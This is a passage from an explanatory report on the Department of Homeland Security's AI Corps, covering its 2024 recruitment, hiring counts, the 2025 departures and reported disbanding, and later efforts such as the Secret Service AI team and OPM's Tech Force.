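DHS had hired 31 people for the AI Corps by the end of October 2024, and Boyce put the team at about 50 in January 2025, as the administration changed. The team then shrank quickly. Hysen left that month, DHS was reportedly planning cuts by April, and Boyce left that April. By March 2026, reports suggested that the team had disbanded, according to FedScoop's *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group*, and DHS did not answer questions about it.

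### From advertisement to offer

In February 2024, DHS advertised all 50 jobs in a single notice. It planned to keep the notice open for 60 days, or until it had filled every job, and to review qualified applicants every seven days, so that a strong candidate who applied in the first week would not have to wait two months for an answer, by which time a company might have made an offer.

The jobs were at grade GS-15, which Federal News Network reported as paying $123,000 to $191,900. The lower figure was base pay before any adjustment for location, which is probably why a later notice for the same work, DHS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technology Expert*, started at $143,736. Applicants did not need a degree, but they needed a year of experience equivalent to the next grade down, which could come from a private company. The high grade narrowed the pay gap with technology companies but did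 not close it. Hysen was counting on the department's mission to attract people anyway, and asked where else they could use AI to fight fentanyl trafficking or child sexual abuse.

The jobs were remote, with only some travel and on-site duties, which opened them to people who would not move to Washington. Federal Times noted that many agencies were ordering employees back to the office at the time.

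DHS titled its first notice "IT Specialist (Artificial Intelligence)", after the government's name for the occupation. Outside government, an IT specialist is often someone who fixes computers, so a machine learning engineer looking for work might well have overlooked the notice. When DHS advertised again, from 8 July to 6 September 2024, it used the plainer "AI Technology Expert" in the title.

The promise about résumés made less difference than it seemed to. Federal résumés tend to be long because personnel staff look for explicit evidence that an applicant meets each requirement, and DHS kept that rule even though it accepted ordinary résumés. In its questionnaire for the second round, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technology Expert* (2024), DHS warned that a résumé had to show explicitly how the applicant met the requirements, which included attention to detail, customer service, oral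 communication and problem solving. It would rule out anyone whose résumé did not cover them. Applicants could send a single page, but DHS advised them to make sure it covered the required experience in detail, which is hard to do in so little space.

DHS also changed how it described the work. In the first notice, it described one broad job for someone who knew AI, delivered products, led mixed teams and influenced policy. Later it listed eight specialties, including AI security, data science, human-centered design and policy development, and asked applicants to choose the one that suited them best, so a security engineer no longer had to qualify as a product manager too.

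Subject experts then reviewed the candidates. This addressed a familiar weakness of federal hiring, in which applicants rate their own skills and personnel staff, who are rarely engineers, have to decide whether to believe them. The Corps' applicants also filled in a questionnaire, but DHS told them it would verify their answers in later steps and remove or mark down anyone who had exaggerated.

Direct-hire authority sped up the offer, but candidates still had to pass a drug test and a background investigation. In the later notice, DHS also required members to be able to obtain and keep a security clearance, so vetting, the slowest part of the process, may have become slower.

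DHS reserved the right to share its applicant lists with its components and other agencies. Most qualified applicants would not get a job in the Corps, but another office could hire them from the list without advertising a job of its own.

### The counts

Mayorkas said in April 2024 that over 3,000 people had applied, or about 60 for each job. FedScoop later reported a total of more than 14,000 applicants, many from large technology companies such as Meta and Google. If both numbers are right, most applied after April, probably in response to the second advertisement.

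| Date | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Over 3,000 applications | Mayorkas, in Axios |
| 25 June 2024 | First 10 hires announced | DHS |
| 30 October 2024 | 31 hires since February | DHS fact sheet, in FedScoop |
| January 2025 | About 50 members | Boyce |
| March 2026 (looking back) | More than 14,000 applications in all | FedScoop |

DHS took 20 weeks to announce its first ten hires. It then added 21 in about four months, or roughly five a month, close to the pace the goal had required from the start. To reach 50 by the end of December, it had to add another 19 in two months, almost twice that pace. This is possible, because the second advertisement closed only in September and people hired through it could have finished their checks late in the year.

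But Boyce's number is approximate and refers to January. FedScoop wrote that the Corps had "50 positions" at its height, but some of those may have been empty. Maryland, which later hired Boyce as its senior adviser on responsible AI, credited him with leading "50 senior experts", but it was announcing his appointment and gave no date for the figure.

DHS therefore came close to its goal and may have reached it. The last dated official count for 2024 is 31, and the Corps had about 50 members by January 2025, according to its director. These counts do not establish whether DHS met the goal within 2024, because they do not show how many people joined in November and December.

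### The first ten hires

Despite the recruiting trip to Silicon Valley, eight of DHS's first ten hires had already worked for the government or on its projects, judging by the biographies in its June 2024 release. The other two were a founder of healthcare startups and a former Google product manager who had led YouTube's work on elections and misinformation.

Three of the ten had been product managers. Most of the others were data scientists or engineers. The group also included the former chief technology officer of the U.S. Naval Observatory and a Pentagon official with a background in buying technology.

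The high share of hires with government experience may partly reflect timing, since people who have already passed a federal background check can often start sooner. The first ten hires are also a small sample of a team that grew to about 50. Still, the trip to Mountain View had modest results in the first round of hiring.

### The departures of 2025

Hysen left DHS in January 2025. Larrimore, the chief technology officer, took over as chief AI officer and led about 150 employees and contractors in the combined role, according to Nextgov/FCW.

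The Corps was vulnerable when agencies dismissed large numbers of probationary employees early in the Trump administration. Nearly everyone on the team had joined within the past twelve months, and DHS had warned applicants that they might have to serve a probationary year. Yet Boyce has said that nobody was fired while he was there. That fits what Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, later said in FedScoop's *Trump’s Tech Force treads familiar ground for former government tech leaders*. Kupor had no data on recent AI hires but doubted that any organization would have let go of AI talent it wanted to keep.

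An index of news reports at George Mason University lists a Federal News Network story from 3 April 2025 headlined "DHS plans to slash HQ workforce, including AI experts". Four days later Kristi Noem, the new secretary, emailed the department's employees three options for leaving, according to Axios' *Noem pushes voluntary DHS exits, per email*. They could retire early, take a buyout of up to $25,000, or accept deferred resignation, with a short period of paid leave before they left. They had until 14 April to decide.

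Most of the Corps had little choice. Early retirement is for people with long federal careers, and Noem capped the buyout at the severance pay an employee would have received, which for a recent hire is little or nothing. That left deferred resignation, or staying on a team that DHS reportedly meant to cut. Some members resigned and others took the deferred offer. Boyce left in April, and Larrimore's last day was 25 April. In under four months, the Corps had lost the official who set it up, its director and the director's supervisor.

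Abigail Haddad, a machine learning engineer on the team, gives a harsher account than Boyce. In an opinion piece, FedScoop's *How to make Tech Force work*, she wrote that the administration had dismantled her team, and that she was no longer in government because of what happened to the civil service in 2025. The two accounts are compatible, because Boyce was talking only about dismissals during his own time there. A department can dismantle a team without firing anyone if its members expect to lose their jobs and it pays them to leave first.

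Haddad also described a failure that had little to do with the change of president. The Corps' leaders spent nearly nine months trying to set up computing infrastructure at headquarters so that the senior machine learning engineers DHS had hired could train models, which was part of their job. The infrastructure still did not work when she left. She later heard that DHS had canceled the project because the office could not fund a contractor to act as its security officer, a role the team had not known it needed until many months in.

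The administration gave general reasons for cutting DHS staff. When the department cut 405 employees in February 2025, a spokesperson told ABC News that the aim was to eliminate "egregious waste and incompetence". In April, another spokesperson said that every position should serve the core mission of securing the homeland. In July, after the Supreme Court allowed mass layoffs to go ahead, the department promised to eliminate "non-mission critical positions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Homeland Security Prepares More Staff Cuts Following Court Order* (2025).

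None of these statements mentions the AI Corps. A headquarters technology team is easy to classify as not "mission critical" if the term means agents and officers in the field. That classification is much harder to justify if the term depends on the purpose of the work, because one Corps member had been building a search tool for investigators of smuggling and child sexual abuse.

### How firm the reported disbanding is

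In March 2026, FedScoop wrote that reports, which it did not name, suggested the team "has since disbanded and remaining members were reassigned". It also cited OPM data showing that DHS had lost more than 800 IT managers in 14 months. That total probably includes some Corps members, because the Corps' jobs were in the government's IT management occupation.

Haddad's statement is firmer because she worked there, but in one place she listed only "parts of the AI Corps" among the teams the administration had dismantled. She had left by then, so she could not have seen the end herself. Neither she nor FedScoop gave a date for it.

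The Corps had reportedly disbanded by March 2026. If the report of reassignments is right, some of the people DHS recruited in 2024 stayed at the department afterward.

### The Secret Service's team of ten

The Secret Service, which is part of DHS, has tried to build something similar. Its chief information officer, Chris Kraft, was previously the department's deputy chief technology officer for AI and, according to FedScoop, led the Corps. He formally became the agency's chief information officer at the end of 2025, and in late February 2026 he began advertising for a small AI team, with ten members to start.

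Kraft called the Corps "a great model". His specialists will also work on a problem in one office, then return and move on to the next. Their likely projects include extending the agency's existing AI tools, for example to identify more counterfeit currency.

Kraft did change where the team sits, and he told FedScoop that a team inside a component is much closer to the mission than one that arrives from headquarters "as an external group". The ratio of specialists to employees also supports his approach. Ten specialists for the Secret Service's 8,000 employees is one for every 800, while a full AI Corps would have had one for every 5,200 people at DHS. But other components get no help from a Secret Service team, and a small agency might struggle to recruit its own.

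Kraft also argued more directly than Boyce had against relying on contractors. In Nextgov/FCW's *Secret Service is embedding AI experts across the agency*, he said that an agency gains by employing its own specialists "instead of just contracting for that capability".

### Tech Force

On 15 December 2025 OPM announced the US Tech Force, a program to place technologists in agencies across the government, including DHS. The goal for the first cohort was about 1,000 people, twenty times the size of the Corps. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* notes that this goal was also four times the roughly 250 people the AI talent surge had brought in during its first year.

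DHS hired senior people for the Corps with no fixed end date, while Tech Force mainly recruits people early in their careers for two-year stints. Kupor takes "early in their careers" to mean fewer than about five to seven years of experience. Tech Force's pay of $150,000 to $200,000 is still about what the Corps offered. Kupor argues that a 22-year-old with the technical skills of a GS-15 should earn a GS-15's salary.

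Former members of the US Digital Service told FedScoop that this was a mistake. One of its recruiters had looked for at least ten years of experience, and Amy Paris, a former product manager there, said newcomers with only a couple of years in industry were less likely to succeed in a bureaucracy. Kupor said he did not "buy for a second" the argument against hiring early-career workers. He may be right about their technical ability, but Haddad's account suggests that a lack of technical ability was not what delayed the Corps. If a senior team could not get its computing infrastructure running in nine months, a junior engineer with the same problem could lose more than a third of a two-year term.

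Haddad advised settling on projects before the engineers arrived and letting them build whole products. Her example was DHSChat, which the Corps built in less than six months, with almost a third of its people working on it at one point.

Tech Force started as slowly as the Corps. Five months after its launch, it had hired up to 200 people, but only ten had started work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). By November 2026, about 500 were working in agencies, half the goal, Kupor said in FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed lengthy onboarding for the delays. A General Services Administration official pointed to veterans' preference, which direct hire had allowed DHS to set aside for the Corps.

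An OPM spokesperson said the program would still reach 1,000. Kupor also plans more recruiting drives for single departments, like the one Tech Force began for NASA in March 2026.
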